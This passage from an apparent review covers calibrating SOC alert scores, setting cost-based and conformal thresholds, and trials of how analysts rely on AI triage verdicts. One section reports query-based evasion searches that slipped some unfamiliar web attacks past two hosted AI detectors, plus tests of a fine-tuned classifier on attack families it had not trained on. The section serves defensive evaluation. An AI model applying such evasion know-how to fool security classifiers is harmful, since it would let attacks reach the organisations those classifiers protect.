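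Comparisons of calibration methods have not found one that is best overall. Yousef, Traoré and Briguglio (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, ran about 24,000 simulated experiments and tested two cybersecurity datasets. Platt scaling was stable throughout and did well on small samples, while most methods gave increasingly similar results as the samples grew. But the simulations that compared the methods used equal numbers of both classes, so they provide little evidence about how the methods perform when one class is extremely rare. Yousef and colleagues also fed the scores of several tools into a single logistic regression, which in most experiments gave better probabilities than calibrating one score alone. A SOC whose antivirus and endpoint tools score the same machine could combine those scores in this way.

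*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) reports weaker results for the two standard methods. The study tested 21 classifiers and measured log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Platt scaling improved log-loss in only 49.8% of cases, and isotonic regression made it slightly worse on average. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve than Platt's, helped in 67.1% of cases. Venn–Abers prediction, which fits isotonic regression twice for each new case (once as if it were positive and once as if it were negative), improved log-loss most on average, by about 14%. Explainable boosting machines and some other strong models seldom benefited from any repair. It therefore makes sense to include "no repair" among the options and compare them all on alerts that were not used to fit any of them.

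Because attacks are rare, engineers often rebalance the training data, either by discarding harmless examples (undersampling) or by generating artificial attacks (usually with SMOTE). This can damage scores without anyone noticing. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured the average gap between score and frequency on five public datasets from outside security. On the most unbalanced dataset, with 70 negatives for each positive, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395, mainly because it left only about 50 training examples. F1 rose on average under every kind of rebalancing, so an engineer watching only F1 would have thought the change helped. SMOTE did much less harm, and Platt scaling then cut its average gap from 0.061 to 0.021.

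When the engineer knows how far the training data differed from reality, a formula can replace part of this work. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the correction for a changed base rate. In odds, a score of 0.90 from a model trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts is 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the odds before seeing the alert are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of 0.083. The formula assumes that attacks and harmless alerts each look the same as they did in training. Liu found that the formula fails after SMOTE, because artificial attacks also change what an attack looks like to the model.

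### What a missed attack costs

Let p be the repaired score, c the cost of an investigation, L the loss from a missed attack, and r the chance that an analyst who investigates an attack recognises it. Leaving the alert alone costs pL on average. Investigating costs c for certain, and the attack still gets past the analyst with probability 1 − r, which adds p(1 − r)L. Investigation is the cheaper choice when

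c + p(1 − r)L < pL, or equivalently p × r × L > c

so the threshold is t = c ÷ (rL).

Elkan gives a general formula for any set of four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth, which reduces to this rule when every investigation costs the same. Many papers use a slightly different version, c ÷ (c + L), which counts the investigation as a cost only when the alert turns out to be harmless. With L a hundred times c, the two thresholds are 0.0100 and 0.0099, so the choice hardly matters. Measuring every cost from the same starting point matters more. Elkan criticises a well-known loan dataset that lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. A SOC makes the same kind of mistake if it counts the cleanup after an attack as a cost of investigating it but leaves it out of L.

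Suppose c is $20, which is ten minutes at $120 an hour including software and overheads. L is harder to estimate because it is the expected loss from missing one malicious alert, not the cost of a breach. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's 2024 estimate of $4.88 million for an average breach. If one in 2,440 missed malicious alerts leads to such a breach, L is $2,000. The chance is low because a later alert or a suspicious employee usually stops the attack first, but few SOCs can estimate it to within a factor of ten.

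With r = 1, the threshold is 20 ÷ 2,000 = 0.01. Each row in the table below shows what happens if the SOC investigates that band and everything above it. The total cost is $20 for each investigation plus $2,000 for each missed attack.

| Repaired score | Alerts in band | Malicious in band | Investigations a day | Attacks caught | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 80 | 56 | 80 | 56 | $89,600 |
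| 0.2 to 0.5 | 100 | 24 | 180 | 80 | $43,600 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 120 | 12 | 300 | 92 | $22,000 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 300 | 6 | 600 | 98 | $16,000 |
| Below 0.01 | 9,400 | 2 | 10,000 | 100 | $200,000 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the team investigates 600 alerts and catches 98 attacks. In the band just above it, finding one attack takes 50 investigations, which cost $1,000 and save $2,000. Below the threshold, finding one attack takes 4,700 investigations and costs $94,000.

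Software often comes with a threshold of 0.5, which makes sense only if a false alarm and a miss cost the same. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) set the cost of a miss at ten times that of a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.0909 by the c ÷ (c + L) formula. They ran two classifiers on a public dataset of network attacks. With logistic regression, a threshold of 0.5 on the raw scores missed 23,693 attacks and one of 0.7 missed 32,490. The cost-based threshold on repaired scores missed 2,286 but raised about 7,400 more false alarms than at 0.5, and the total cost fell by more than four-fifths. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated analysts who follow the threshold exactly. Attacks are also far more common in that dataset than in a SOC's queue, where lowering a threshold this far would add many more false alarms for each attack caught.

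### What the team can handle

The example SOC has ten people, who can investigate about 300 alerts a day, but the threshold set by the cost rule would produce 600. The team therefore has to raise the threshold to 0.05, which reduces the number of attacks caught from 98 to 92 and increases the total daily cost from $16,000 to $22,000. The $6,000 difference is what the SOC loses each day by being too small, after subtracting the usual $20 for each extra investigation a larger team would do. A manager can show this figure to whoever sets the budget.

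Alert volume varies, so 300 is an average. With a fixed score of 0.05, a busy day might bring 450 alerts and leave 150 in the queue overnight. Taking the 300 highest scores each day keeps the workload steady, but analysts might investigate an alert that scores 0.06 on Monday and skip one with the same score on Tuesday. With a fixed score and a rule for overflow, such as working from the highest score down and recording the alerts nobody reached, the team can at least see the shortfall.

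Capacity also makes the uncertainty about L less troublesome than it looks. If L is really $200 or $20,000, the rule gives a threshold of 0.1 or 0.001 instead of 0.01. These are the total daily costs in each case:

| Threshold | L = $200 | L = $2,000 | L = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (180 investigations) | $7,600 | $43,600 | $403,600 |
| 0.05 (300 investigations) | $7,600 | $22,000 | $166,000 |
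| 0.01 (600 investigations) | $12,400 | $16,000 | $52,000 |

A team limited to 300 investigations can use 0.05 in all three cases, since no other threshold in the table does better within its capacity. The staffing decision, however, depends on L. Adding capacity for another 300 investigations would lose $4,800 a day if L is $200, but gain $6,000 if it is $2,000 and $114,000 if it is $20,000. Estimating L is therefore more useful for deciding whether to hire than for refining the threshold.

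The example so far assumes that analysts recognise every attack they investigate. If they recognise only 90% of them (r = 0.9), the threshold from the cost rule rises only from 0.010 to 0.011, but the 300 investigations catch about 83 attacks instead of 92. A longer queue could also lower r, because analysts hurry and a smaller share of the alerts they open are real attacks. If r is 0.9 with 300 investigations but drops to 0.8 with 600, the lower threshold catches 98 × 0.8, or about 78 attacks, which is fewer than the higher threshold catches with half as many investigations. These values are illustrative, but a team that lowers its threshold should check that analysts still recognise the attacks that reach them.

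In some systems, more review lowers detection even when r stays the same. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a SOC with analysts who are 90% accurate. Raising the share of raw alert volume they review from 12% to 100% lowers the share of attacks that end in action from 97.1% to 88.5%. It also lowers false alarms that reach action from 12.6% to 0.7%. In this model, unreviewed alerts go straight to action, so each review gives an analyst a chance to dismiss a real attack. In the running example, an unreviewed alert stays closed, so reviewing it can only raise detection.

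### Testing on later alerts

A team should test the threshold the way the SOC will use it, on alerts that nobody had seen when choosing it. The team might train the model on alerts from January to June, fit the repair on July's, choose the threshold on August's and test it on September's. A random split of the same months would put alerts from one intrusion into both the training data and the test, and the model would score well for recognising an attack that was already in its training data.

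Ndichu and colleagues recommend chronological splits for alert filters, and suggest reporting how much the queue shrinks at a fixed miss rate. A threshold of 0.05 shrinks the example queue by 97% and misses 8% of attacks. For tools that rank alerts, they recommend measuring performance at the number of alerts analysts can handle in a day, and comparing it with a ranking by the vendor's severity label alone. If the September test produces 450 alerts a day above 0.05, or if only 4% of alerts scoring around 0.10 are malicious, the threshold is not ready to use. Once it is in service, the team can decide how to change it when they have feedback.

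Even a later month contains mostly familiar attacks. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested unfamiliar ones by removing each of seven families of web attack in turn from the data used for training, repair and setting thresholds. One family was path traversal, in which a request uses sequences such as "../" to reach files it should not. Each model was allowed to escalate 5% of harmless requests. ModernBERT, a fine-tuned language model, escalated nearly all the traversal attacks when it had trained on that family, but only 50% to 81% over ten training runs when it had not. In those runs, it gave 37% to 60% of the traversal attacks a probability below 0.05 of being attacks. The model therefore gave many unfamiliar attacks confident but wrong scores, and no check on familiar attacks would have revealed this.

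Two hosted models, Jev and Clef, escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family within the same budget, though the researchers hadn't trained them. Their vendors don't disclose the training data, which may well include these public attacks. Jev escalated 37% of requests that kept the form of a recent exploit but replaced the attack with ordinary values, so some of its success on these exploits came from the form of the request. A SOC can run both tests on its own alerts by leaving out one type of attack at a time and by replacing the malicious part of an alert with something harmless.

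### Fixing a maximum miss rate instead

Some managers would rather promise to miss no more than 2% of attacks than estimate what a missed attack costs. They can set a threshold from confirmed attacks alone, without calibrated scores. The team scores 49 confirmed attacks that the model did not train on, uses the lowest score as the threshold, and sends every alert at or above it to an analyst.

The reasoning takes only one step. If the next attack comes from the same source as the 49, it is equally likely to occupy any position when all 50 are ranked by score. The threshold misses it only if it ranks last, and the chance of that is 1 in 50, or 2%. If the team has n attacks and sets the threshold so that k of them fall below it, the expected miss rate is at most

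(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

With 99 attacks, the team could let one fall below the threshold and still promise an expected miss rate of at most 2%. With fewer than 49, it could not promise this even if none fell below. This guarantee is a simple case of the one that *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves for any error that cannot increase as the system becomes more cautious.

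The 2% is an average over all the sets of 49 attacks the team might have collected, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains for the general theorem. The team has only one set, and if those attacks happened to score unusually high, the threshold is too high as well. The true miss rate has about a 37% chance of exceeding 2% and about an 8% chance of exceeding 5%. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), which applies a conformal bound to automated triage, gives the same caveat about individual samples.

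A stronger guarantee requires more attacks. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which also picks the threshold from ranked scores but keeps the error below the limit with high probability. With the threshold at the lowest attack score, a team needs 149 attacks to be 95% confident that it will miss no more than 2% of future attacks. With 49, it can be 95% confident only that it will miss no more than about 6%.

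All of this depends on exchangeability, which means that the next attack could just as well have been any of the earlier ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of each polyp that a medical-image model missed, and the average over 1,000 random splits of the images was 9.87%. Random splitting makes the past and future cases alike. Polyps also don't change to avoid detection, as attackers can.

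An attacker who can query a scoring model will keep the versions of an attack that score low and discard the rest, so the next attack is far more likely than 1 in 50 to rank last. Kisielewicz and colleagues ran such a search against Jev, guided by the probabilities it returned, and got 43% of the unfamiliar attacks past it within 300 queries. Jev's answers vary, and when the successful attacks were resubmitted, it escalated them in 60% of its answers. Clef gives the same answer every time, so the 26% of attacks that got past it within 150 queries continued to do so. An attacker without access to the model can still try a technique that the 49 attacks did not include.

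The confirmed attacks are also a biased sample. A SOC confirms attacks mostly by investigating high-scoring alerts, so attacks that scored too low to be investigated are missing from its records, and the lowest recorded score is higher than the true minimum. Threat hunting and user reports find some of the missing attacks. Twenty alerts from one intrusion should count as one attack because their scores are not independent.

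Even when the condition holds, the promise covers only whether attacks reach the queue, and analysts may still fail to recognise them. The team also needs enough capacity to meet it. In the running example, a 2% miss rate needs a threshold of about 0.01 and 600 investigations, so a team that can manage only 300 has to promise a miss rate of 8% or hire more analysts. Buyers should also check what a quoted percentage refers to. At a threshold of 0.05, 99.9% of the uninvestigated alerts are harmless, which sounds much better than missing 8% of attacks, though both figures describe the same threshold.

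### Different thresholds for different alerts

A missed attack on a test laptop does less damage than one on a domain controller, the server that manages an organisation's accounts. If L is $400 for the laptop and $50,000 for the server, the cost rule gives thresholds of 0.05 and 0.0004. The threshold also depends on the cost of investigation. For the same L, it is six times as high for an alert that takes an hour to check, at $120, as for one that takes ten minutes. Elkan uses the example of card fraud, where the bank could lose the amount of the transaction, so the right decision depends on that amount as well as on the probability of fraud.

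When the team can't review every alert, it can rank them by expected saving per minute of work (p × r × L divided by the minutes needed) and work down the list until the day's time runs out. If r = 1 and each alert takes ten minutes, a domain-controller alert with p = 0.03 and L = $50,000 has an expected saving of $150 a minute, compared with $80 for an ordinary alert with p = 0.40 and L = $2,000. A single threshold of p = 0.05 would have left the domain-controller alert unread, even though its expected saving per minute is higher.

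The same idea gives fixed thresholds, which are easier to explain. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.05 with an L of $2,000 implies that an investigation costs $100. Of that, $80 is the value of what else the analyst could have investigated. Using $100 for every asset gives the domain controller a threshold of 0.002. If this produces more than 300 alerts a day in total, the team raises the $100 until the total is within that limit.

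If each alert type has its own threshold, its scores need to be checked separately. A score of 0.10 can be right on average even if 20% of the malware alerts at that score are real and only 2% of the sign-in alerts are. A reliability table that combines all alerts will not show this difference. Splitting the data also leaves fewer confirmed attacks for each type. With ten alert types, each with its own 2% miss rate, every type needs at least 49 confirmed attacks. Most SOCs will have to group similar types and set thresholds for the rare ones by judgement.

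### Two thresholds

With two thresholds, the system closes alerts below the lower one, sends those in between to an analyst, and acts immediately on those above the upper one, for example by isolating a laptop from the network. The cost rule gives the lower threshold. Whether to let the system close alerts by itself is a separate decision with its own conditions.

The upper threshold depends on what a mistaken action costs. Suppose that isolating an employee's laptop unnecessarily costs $500 in lost work, and that isolating it during a real attack stops the attack. If analysts were perfect and immediate, review would cost only $20, and automatic action would be worthwhile when (1 − p) × $500 is less than $20, that is, when the score is above 0.96. Real analysts miss some attacks, and an attack does damage while the alert waits. If r is 0.9 and the delay costs $300 in each real attack, review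 costs $20 + p × ($200 + $300), and the upper threshold falls to 0.48. In the running example, the system would then act on roughly the 80 alerts that score 0.5 or above, and 24 employees a day would have their laptops isolated unnecessarily. If a manager finds that number unacceptable, the $500 estimate is probably too low.

The limit in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* applies to wrong automatic decisions as a share of all attack alerts, not as a share of the alerts that the system decides alone. If the limit is 2% and the system decides a tenth of those attack alerts, up to a fifth of its decisions on them could be wrong.

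Choosing two thresholds at once also requires more evidence. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) used a three-way scheme for intensive care alarms, with a 5% limit on the share of genuine alarms silenced. The statistical correction grows with every policy the team considers, so a team with a long list of candidates may have too little evidence to certify any of them, even if one is good. Choosing the list on separate data first raised the number of data splits with a certified policy from 1 to 8 out of 15. A SOC with a few dozen confirmed attacks should therefore test only three or four pairs of thresholds, chosen in advance on older alerts.

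## Experiments on how far analysts follow AI verdicts

An analyst's chance of recognising an attack, r in the cost rule, depends partly on what the tool displays. Many tools show a verdict next to the alert, and an analyst who reads "harmless" before opening the evidence may search less carefully for an attack. A few experiments have tested how strongly people follow such verdicts in security tasks. The most useful ones deliberately include wrong verdicts, because only these can show whether analysts notice the tool's mistakes.

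### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice, though some researchers count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that neither measure distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice.

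Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that do. The person decides once alone and once more after seeing the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets the rates out as ratios of counts, which in words are:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = initial errors corrected after right advice ÷ all initial errors followed by right advice

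relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct judgements kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct judgements followed by wrong advice

Suppose an analyst judges 100 alerts alone and then sees the tool's verdicts, 80 of which are right. The analyst and the tool are both right on 60 alerts and both wrong on 10. Only the tool is right on 20, and only the analyst is right on the other 10. After seeing the verdicts, the analyst corrects 15 of those 20 errors but also abandons 6 of those 10 correct judgements.

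| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the tool | 91 of 100 |
| Switch fraction | Decisions changed after the verdict | 21 of 100 |
| RAIR | Errors corrected where the tool was right | 15 of 20, or 0.75 |
| RSR | Correct judgements kept where the tool was wrong | 4 of 10, or 0.40 |

The analyst's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%. A colleague with the same starting judgements might correct only 11 of the 20 errors and abandon all 10 correct judgements. The colleague would also agree with the tool 91 times and switch 21 times, but would end at 71% accuracy. A count of reversals, like the one *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) took from its interaction logs, would not distinguish the two analysts.

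Many studies define over-reliance as the share of wrong verdicts that people accept. The first analyst accepted 16 of 20 wrong verdicts, but would have got 10 of those 16 cases wrong without any advice. Schemmer and colleagues ask for a first decision to separate people the AI misled from those who would have made the mistake anyway.

The two-step method may make people think harder than they normally would, because they have to commit to an answer before seeing the verdict. In a working queue, the verdict is already on the screen when the analyst opens the alert. The alternative is to compare people who see verdicts with a control group who don't.

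### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial with a control group. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial tested a Microsoft product that reads emails employees have reported as suspicious, gives each one a verdict, and writes a short reason.

The participants were 167 security analysts from outside the company, after Bono had excluded 13 people who scored below 40%. Of the 167, 44 had less than a year's experience and 58 had more than three years'. Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or harmless and could not go back to change an answer. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

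- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the emails that the agent had called malicious came first.
- The "Blind" group (59) had the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had sorted the queue.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 real emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. For example, he gave a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365 a "harmless" verdict, with the agent's reason for a harmless Microsoft 365 email. Every queue held 23 emails with correct verdicts (4 malicious and 19 harmless), one attack wrongly called harmless and one harmless email wrongly called malicious. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "harmless" verdicts were correct, which matched the queue exactly.

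Analysts earned four points for each attack they identified and one for each harmless email. Their pay depended on points and speed, and ranged from $35 to $85 for anyone who finished in good faith.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Control | Aware | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Malicious | 82% | 88% | 0.367 |
| "Malicious", wrong | Malicious | 48% | 54% | 0.568 |
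| "Harmless", correct | Harmless | 65% | 86% | 0.009 |
| "Harmless", wrong | Harmless | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |

The last row matters most for a SOC. Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, against 17% in the control group, so r in the cost rule fell from 0.83 to 0.54 for these emails. Correct "harmless" verdicts also had a large effect, because analysts working alone had wrongly reported about a third of the harmless emails.

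The paper's abstract says that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts", which fits the results. The discussion section drops the word "malicious" and says that analysts do not simply rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts, which is too broad because they followed the "harmless" verdicts a good deal. Even the narrower claim has only modest support, because each analyst saw one harmless email with a wrong "malicious" verdict, so the comparison rests on about 108 answers. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points fewer false alarms to 25 more.

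The Aware group also spent 53% longer on each malicious email than the control group, which Bono reads as a sign of diligence. The table gives the times as 2.8 and 1.9 seconds, but they must be minutes. Five malicious emails at 2.8 and twenty harmless ones at 1.8 come to 50, close to the table's figure of 50.5 for the whole queue. Analysts therefore spent around two minutes on each email, which is a plausible pace for triage.

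The extra time may have little to do with the verdicts. The Aware group saw nearly all its malicious emails among the first five, when people are still learning a task and work slowly, while the control group saw them throughout the queue. A comparison with the Blind group could settle this, since it saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts. However, Bono doesn't report separate times for the Blind group or how often it missed the planted attacks. The rise from 17% to 46% therefore combines the effects of the verdict and the order, although order alone seems unlikely to explain most of it.

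In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. About 83% of this gain comes from a calculation in which analysts read only the emails that the agent called malicious and the agent closes the rest. The 6.5 figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. With the planted error rates and a queue in which 20% of emails are malicious, it drops to 3.1. A SOC deciding whether to let a tool close emails this way needs evidence about the tool as well as the analysts.

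### Was that reliance excessive?

A higher miss rate does not by itself prove that the analysts relied on the agent too much. Relying on the agent let some attacks through, but it also prevented many false alarms, and 19 of the agent's 20 "harmless" verdicts were correct.

Over those 20 emails, the Aware group correctly closed about 4.0 more harmless emails than the control group (19 × 0.21) but missed 0.29 more attacks (1 × 0.29). This trade is worthwhile if a missed attack is less than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm (4.0 ÷ 0.29).

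| | False alarms per 20 "harmless" verdicts | Attacks missed | Total cost if a miss costs 4 false alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.7 | 0.17 | 7.3 | 23.7 |
| Aware | 2.7 | 0.46 | 4.5 | 48.7 |

The trial's scoring penalised a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, so following the agent was the better strategy for its analysts. In the running example, a miss costs 100 times as much as an investigation, and at that ratio the same behaviour doubles the total cost.

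The break-even point of 14 is approximate. With one planted attack for each analyst, 46% and 17% correspond to about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. Given the statistical uncertainty in that difference alone, the break-even point could be between about 9 and 32.

It also depends on how often a "harmless" verdict is wrong, which was 1 time in 20 here. About 12% of the emails in the real collection were malicious. In such a queue, an agent with 80% precision and recall would be wrong on about 2.7% of its "harmless" verdicts, and the break-even point would rise to 26. For a SOC where a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, relying on the agent this much is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 140 "harmless" verdicts is wrong. Such a tool is possible, since only 8 of the 9,700 alerts below a threshold of 0.05 in the running example are attacks. But all these figures hold only if analysts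 would follow a better tool as far as they followed this one, and they may well check less when errors are rarer.

The analysts agreed with 86% of the agent's correct "harmless" verdicts but only 46% of its wrong ones, so they must have used the evidence in the emails rather than following the agent blindly. Bono recorded no first decisions, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated directly, but both can be estimated from group averages if we assume that a verdict never pushed anyone towards the opposite answer. For "harmless" verdicts, RAIR is then about 0.60, because the error rate on harmless emails fell from 35% to 14%, and RSR is about 0.65, because the share of analysts who caught the planted attack fell from 83% to 54%.

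### Explanations in a drone security trial

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested whether explanations help people notice when a model that detects attacks on drones is wrong. The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning but were not necessarily security analysts. The researchers split them evenly into three groups, all of which saw the model's verdicts. The first group had no explanation. The second had a dashboard with SHAP charts, examples of what would have changed the verdict, and a way to alter the inputs and run the model again. The third could get the same evidence by asking a language model questions.

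Each person judged the same 20 alerts before and after using the interface. The researchers chose the alerts so that the model was wrong on six. They also mixed high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts so that the model's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switch fraction | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
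| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The conversation group was hardly more accurate than if it had accepted all 20 verdicts, which would have given an accuracy of 0.70. It also abandoned nearly all of its correct judgements when the model disagreed with them. Trust ratings were almost the same for the conversation and the dashboard (4.23 and 4.20), so a SOC that only surveyed its analysts would have seen no difference between the two.

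The drop in RSR is probably less certain than the paper suggests. If people could only answer yes or no to each verdict, the agreement and accuracy figures imply that they accepted about 4.2 of the six wrong verdicts with no explanation, 4.2 with the dashboard and 4.8 with the conversation. By this estimate, the dashboard led people to accept more correct verdicts (13.0 of 14 instead of 10.6) but no more wrong ones, which fits poorly with a halved RSR. RSR excludes alerts that a person initially misjudged, so each person's rate is based on at most six alerts, and a difference in first judgements between the groups could change it substantially.

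The significance tests raise another doubt. Nguyen and colleagues report a test statistic of 38 for RSR, but their averages and spreads for 57 people suggest a value nearer 10. The reported value for accuracy is about as expected. Perhaps they treated several observations from each person as independent in the reliance tests. A value of 10 would still be significant for RSR, but the improvement in RAIR would probably not be.

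### Early errors and confident wording

Neither of these trials tracked how reliance changes over a session. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people triage a stream of simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. They logged each decision and its timing, and occasionally asked participants to explain their reasoning. Some participants checked less and less during the session and described their later decisions as "obvious". Others who saw a bad recommendation early kept checking and overriding the tool even after it had improved. Participants also accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was firm than when it was hedged.

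These claims are plausible, and they matter for a new deployment, where a bad first week could put analysts off a tool for months. But the evidence for them is weak, because the paper reports no sample size or statistical tests and many participants were stand-ins for SOC analysts. Everyone also saw the same alerts in the same order with the same tool behaviour, so the study cannot show whether early errors made people sceptical. The sceptical group may have contained the people who noticed the error, or who were sceptical to begin with. Showing half the participants the errors early and the other half late would separate these explanations.

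### Studies that measured help but not reliance

Some studies compare people with and without AI but do not run controlled tests of how they respond to wrong advice. For *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) ran two focus groups of master's students with backgrounds in cybersecurity. Eleven students worked without AI, and ten could use any language model. The tasks covered phishing, passwords, suspicious logins, log files and defence strategies.

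The students with a language model did better than those without one on most of the easy and medium tasks. The largest gap was on a legitimate email, which 88% of students with a model recognised as legitimate, compared with 18% of those without. The advantage was less consistent on harder tasks. When matching defences to threats, students with a model often chose redundancy (keeping spare systems) for attacks that it does little to stop, and several chose the wrong defence in a later question.

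Pekaric and colleagues see signs of automation bias in these errors, but their design can't confirm it because they let students choose when to consult a model and didn't record what the students had decided beforehand. They also report that students with more psychological resilience gained more from the help (rank correlation 0.92). That correlation comes from ten people whose resilience scores barely differed (standard deviation 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30), so it would be unwise to choose or train analysts based on it.

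A much larger trial has the same limitation. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two alerts either by hand or with a tool from Dropzone AI, a vendor that supported the project. One alert concerned a cloud storage bucket and the other failed logins. People with the tool finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second, and were 22% and 29% more accurate. Over the session, reports from people working by hand became 27% less detailed, while those from people with the tool stayed as detailed or became slightly more so. The Alliance says that its own analysts interpreted the data and that Dropzone had no influence on the content.

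Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't* describes the participants as security professionals, and the Alliance says their experience varied. The alerts were escalated ones, where "humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", according to the report as quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). The published results include no case in which the tool was wrong. Researchers scored the investigations against an expert's ideal answer, so a participant who copied a correct AI report would have done very well. The trial is good evidence that a working tool helps with such alerts, but it doesn't show what happens when the tool fails.

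### Experiments on false-alarm rates

A threshold also affects analysts who see no verdict, because it determines what share of their alerts are real. Layman and Roden (2023) varied this share in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, using alarms from the *Cry Wolf* platform. They recruited 52 people at a university, mostly through computing courses and mailing lists, and analysed the results of 51. The participants played junior analysts and used a written playbook to decide whether to escalate or dismiss each of 50 impossible-travel alarms. In one group 25 of the alarms (50%) were false, and in the other 43 (86%) were. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

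In the running example, about 56% of the alerts in the queue are false at a threshold of 0.2 and about 84% at a threshold of 0.01, so the two groups roughly match two thresholds that a SOC might choose between.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Real attacks escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were real attacks (median) | 80% | 33% |
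| All decisions correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Layman and Roden emphasise the fall in precision from 80% to 33%, and conclude that a detector with fewer false alarms would make analysts more accurate. But precision fell mostly because the second group saw more false alarms than the first (43 instead of 25) and far fewer real attacks. Calculated from the mean scores, people in the second group wrongly escalated about 23% of the false alarms they saw, compared with about 28% in the first, so they were no worse at recognising them.

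The second group took about 40% longer to judge the same number of alarms, at 21.4 seconds per alarm instead of 15.6. Layman and Roden suggest that people may check more when they can't rely on an alarm, or that seven real attacks may have been too few to learn what one looks like. If ten-minute investigations slowed down by the same proportion, a team sized for 300 alerts a day would get through only about 220. The capacity figure used to set a threshold may therefore depend on the threshold itself. These were short tasks with inexperienced people, so a SOC should measure the effect in its own queue before planning around it.

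The experiment found no significant change in the share of real attacks that people caught, but it can't rule one out, because the mean dropped by nine points and each person in the second group saw only seven attacks. Attacks can also be much rarer in real SOC queues than in a set where 86% of alarms are false. Layman and Roden cite a phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in which detection suffered when only about 1% of the emails were malicious. They also cite an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), in which people practised on alarms that were either 52% or 12% real and then took the same test. The 52% group caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that new analysts should practise on a set with plenty of real attacks before they join a queue that has few.

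### Professionals, students and numeric scores

| Experiment | Participants | What they saw | Controlled test of wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 167 security analysts | Verdict and written reason | Yes, two planted errors each |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 people with varying SOC experience | AI investigation | None reported |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 57 people with AI experience | Verdict, with or without explanation | Yes, six alerts of 20 |
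| Malamas and Koutras | Number not given, partly stand-ins | Recommendation with confidence cues | Misleading advice, same order for all |
| Pekaric and colleagues | 21 master's students | Language model on request | No |
| Layman and Roden | 51, mostly students | Alarms without further advice | Does not apply |

Bono's is the only one of these trials that measured how professional analysts respond to verdicts known to be wrong. The shortage of professional participants extends beyond security, as 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers. Students may be a fair substitute in some SOCs, where newcomers do much of the triage, but they are a poor guide to senior analysts, who know which servers and accounts belong to their organisation and can use that knowledge to overrule a tool.

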